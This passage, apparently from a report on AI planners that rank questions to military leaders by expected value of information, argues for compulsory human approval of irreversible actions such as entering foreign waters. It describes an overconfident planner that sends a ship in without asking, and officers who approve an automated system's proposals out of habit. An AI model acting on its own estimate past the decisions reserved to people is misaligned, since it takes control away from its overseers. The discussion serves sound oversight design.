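A more worrying failure occurs when the same error makes a question important and leads the planner to skip it. Suppose the planner reads an old agreement and assigns a 99% probability to having permission. Entering now has an expected loss of 2 and staying out has one of 9.9, so the planner sends the ship in without asking. By its estimate, even a perfect answer would reduce the expected loss by only 2, which is no more than the penalty for asking. But if the agreement has lapsed and the true chance of permission is 80%, the expected loss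 from entering is 40.

### Should some decisions always go to a human?

The overconfident planner is the best argument for a rule that sends certain decisions to a human wherever they fall in the ranking. EVOI is calculated from the planner's own probabilities and losses, so when those are wrong, the ranking is least reliable where a person most needs to step in. A rule that a named official must approve entry into foreign waters works however sure the planner is. If all the inputs were right, compulsory questions would add no information worth the person's attention, because the planner would already ask whenever an answer was worth having.

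The choice of aim also belongs to the leaders, however well the planner can predict it. Without an answer, the planner would prepare to end the blockade, although it rates that as the less likely of the two aims, because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. That may be sensible contingency planning, but a program should not choose the larger war on those grounds.

The case against such rules is that compulsory questions use up the attention people need to judge well. Making all six questions compulsory would give a total value of 13.3 and a total burden of 12, for a net value of 1.3, compared with 5.8 for the best two. The net value would be even lower if the sixth question were more of a burden than the first.

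People may also stop thinking about what they approve. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that keeps reassigning units as their condition changes. It produces proposals at its own pace, however many officers are available to check them, so officers have the least time for each proposal when the fighting is most intense. Approval rates rise both as the system improves and as approving becomes a habit, and it is hard to tell which is the cause. If officers approve nearly everything, the system is in effect making the decisions. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often people reject a proposal and why. The scenario provides no data, but they cite research in which operators monitored automation less closely as it became more reliable.

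Rules based on types of action can also miss what matters. The same hypothetical system might propose two similar-looking reassignments, one moving a maintenance unit between support areas and the other moving the unit protecting the main attack an hour before it begins. Requiring approval for every reassignment would make the second hard to spot among many like the first, while exempting reassignments would let it through without review. A planner that works out how each change would affect the plan is more likely to detect the difference.

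Both sides have a point, and much of the disagreement goes away if the rule applies to actions instead of questions. The planner may not send a ship into the third state's waters until the right official has approved it. The leaders then have to decide only when a plan would send the ship in, which is when the overconfident planner needs stopping. A compulsory question about permission would have taken up their time in every plan.

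The aim needs both an early question, which the ranking already recommends, and compulsory approval before anyone acts. If leaders first see the aim when they are asked to approve the operation, the staff may have spent weeks preparing for the wrong one. Leaders short of time might then accept the plan because no other is finished.

Each rule also needs a safe action for when approval doesn't come. If the planner couldn't continue without an answer about the ceasefire, it would halt three times in four at the reply rates assumed here. A better rule would require approval before the force stands down and keep the force in place until then. The rule also needs to name someone else with the authority to answer if staying in place becomes dangerous.

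In this case, the list of compulsory approvals probably needs three entries: starting an operation to end the blockade, entering the third state's waters, and standing down while ships are still held. Each would be hard to undo and would commit the leaders to something only they can decide. The questions about the port, the trade-off and the route can stay in the ranking.

### Has anyone ranked real military questions this way?

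A short search found no published work that ranks real questions to commanders or political leaders by EVOI while allowing for wrong and late answers. Several projects do similar work, but they either rank what intelligence services should collect or sort information already collected.

The nearest precedent is Kelly and Peterson's work for the Pentagon half a century ago, which valued information on the same principle as EVOI. One study looked at whether to gather more intelligence before a possible evacuation from Cyprus, which would be needed if fighting broke out between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. The analysts calculated what a perfect forecast would be worth and concluded that extra collection for that scenario should cost no more than $360,000.

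An upper limit like this is useful because nobody has to estimate how accurate the intelligence would be. The planner in the strait could use the same kind of limit. With perfect answers, the permission question is worth 2 and the route question is worth nothing. If a question must be worth more than 2 to justify asking it, the planner can drop both without anyone estimating an error rate or a reply time.

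A second study valued the information that each US defence attaché office sent home. The analysts weighted each country's importance by the chance that the wanted information would arise there and the chance that the attaché would be able to collect and report it. This resembles multiplying a question's value by the chance of a reply. Some valuable offices cost very little, and some expensive ones produced little of value. The study wasn't a full EVOI calculation, because each country's importance came from analysts' ratings rather than from a particular decision.

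Kelly, Peterson and colleagues (1974), in *Decision Theory Research*, an earlier progress report from the same project, tried to value intelligence by its effect on national decisions about strategic forces. This was difficult mainly because a decision about information affects many later decisions, which the analysts also had to model. They also doubted the usual assumption that people will make the best choice once they have the information, and they proposed treating later choices as uncertain events with their own probabilities. The calculations for the strait make the assumption they doubted. If the leaders might ignore the plan that best fits their stated aim, the 6.8 is wrong, and it isn't obvious whether it is too high or too low.

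A project for the Defense Intelligence Agency came closest to ranking questions. It modelled decision makers' information needs by how much the intelligence would be worth to them. Kelly and Peterson say decision makers often don't realize how little the information they have differs from perfect information. The detailed report is classified, so outsiders can't check whether the project ranked real requirements or how well the ranking held up.

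In more recent work, Robinson (2021), of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, applied invented probabilities to a real event. *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* examines the seizure of the tanker Aegean II off Somalia in August 2020, when early reports disagreed about whether pirates or local police had boarded it. Robinson scored new evidence by how much it would change the probability of each explanation. Uncertain evidence against the police explanation scored about four times as high as equally uncertain evidence against a media report supporting that explanation.

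Robinson chose this measure partly because scoring evidence by how much it reduces uncertainty can reward evidence that merely confirms the favourite explanation. That is a fair criticism of information gain. EVOI avoids the problem similarly, by giving no credit for confirming a plan that the planner would follow anyway. The two measures still differ, because evidence could overturn the explanation for a seizure without changing what the navy should do about it. Robinson leaves the cost of collecting evidence for others to add, and says that analysts currently weigh it by experience.

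Other military research uses the phrase "value of information" for a different task. *Investigation of Ranking Methods Within the Military Value of Information* (Etesamipour and Hammell, 2020) compares ways of combining experts' opinions about which pieces of information matter most. This could help a commander with too many reports to read, but it doesn't identify what to ask.

Newer tests of language models cover the step before ranking, which is working out what to ask. *MA-Bench* (2026) gives models a packet of planning documents, some incomplete or in conflict, and has them carry out mission analysis, the step of US joint planning in which the staff first makes its own judgements. This includes stating what the commander still needs to know before deciding. A model that does this well would produce a list like the six questions here. To rank them, the planner would still need to estimate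 how much harm each wrong assumption would do and, realistically, how likely the leaders are to reply.
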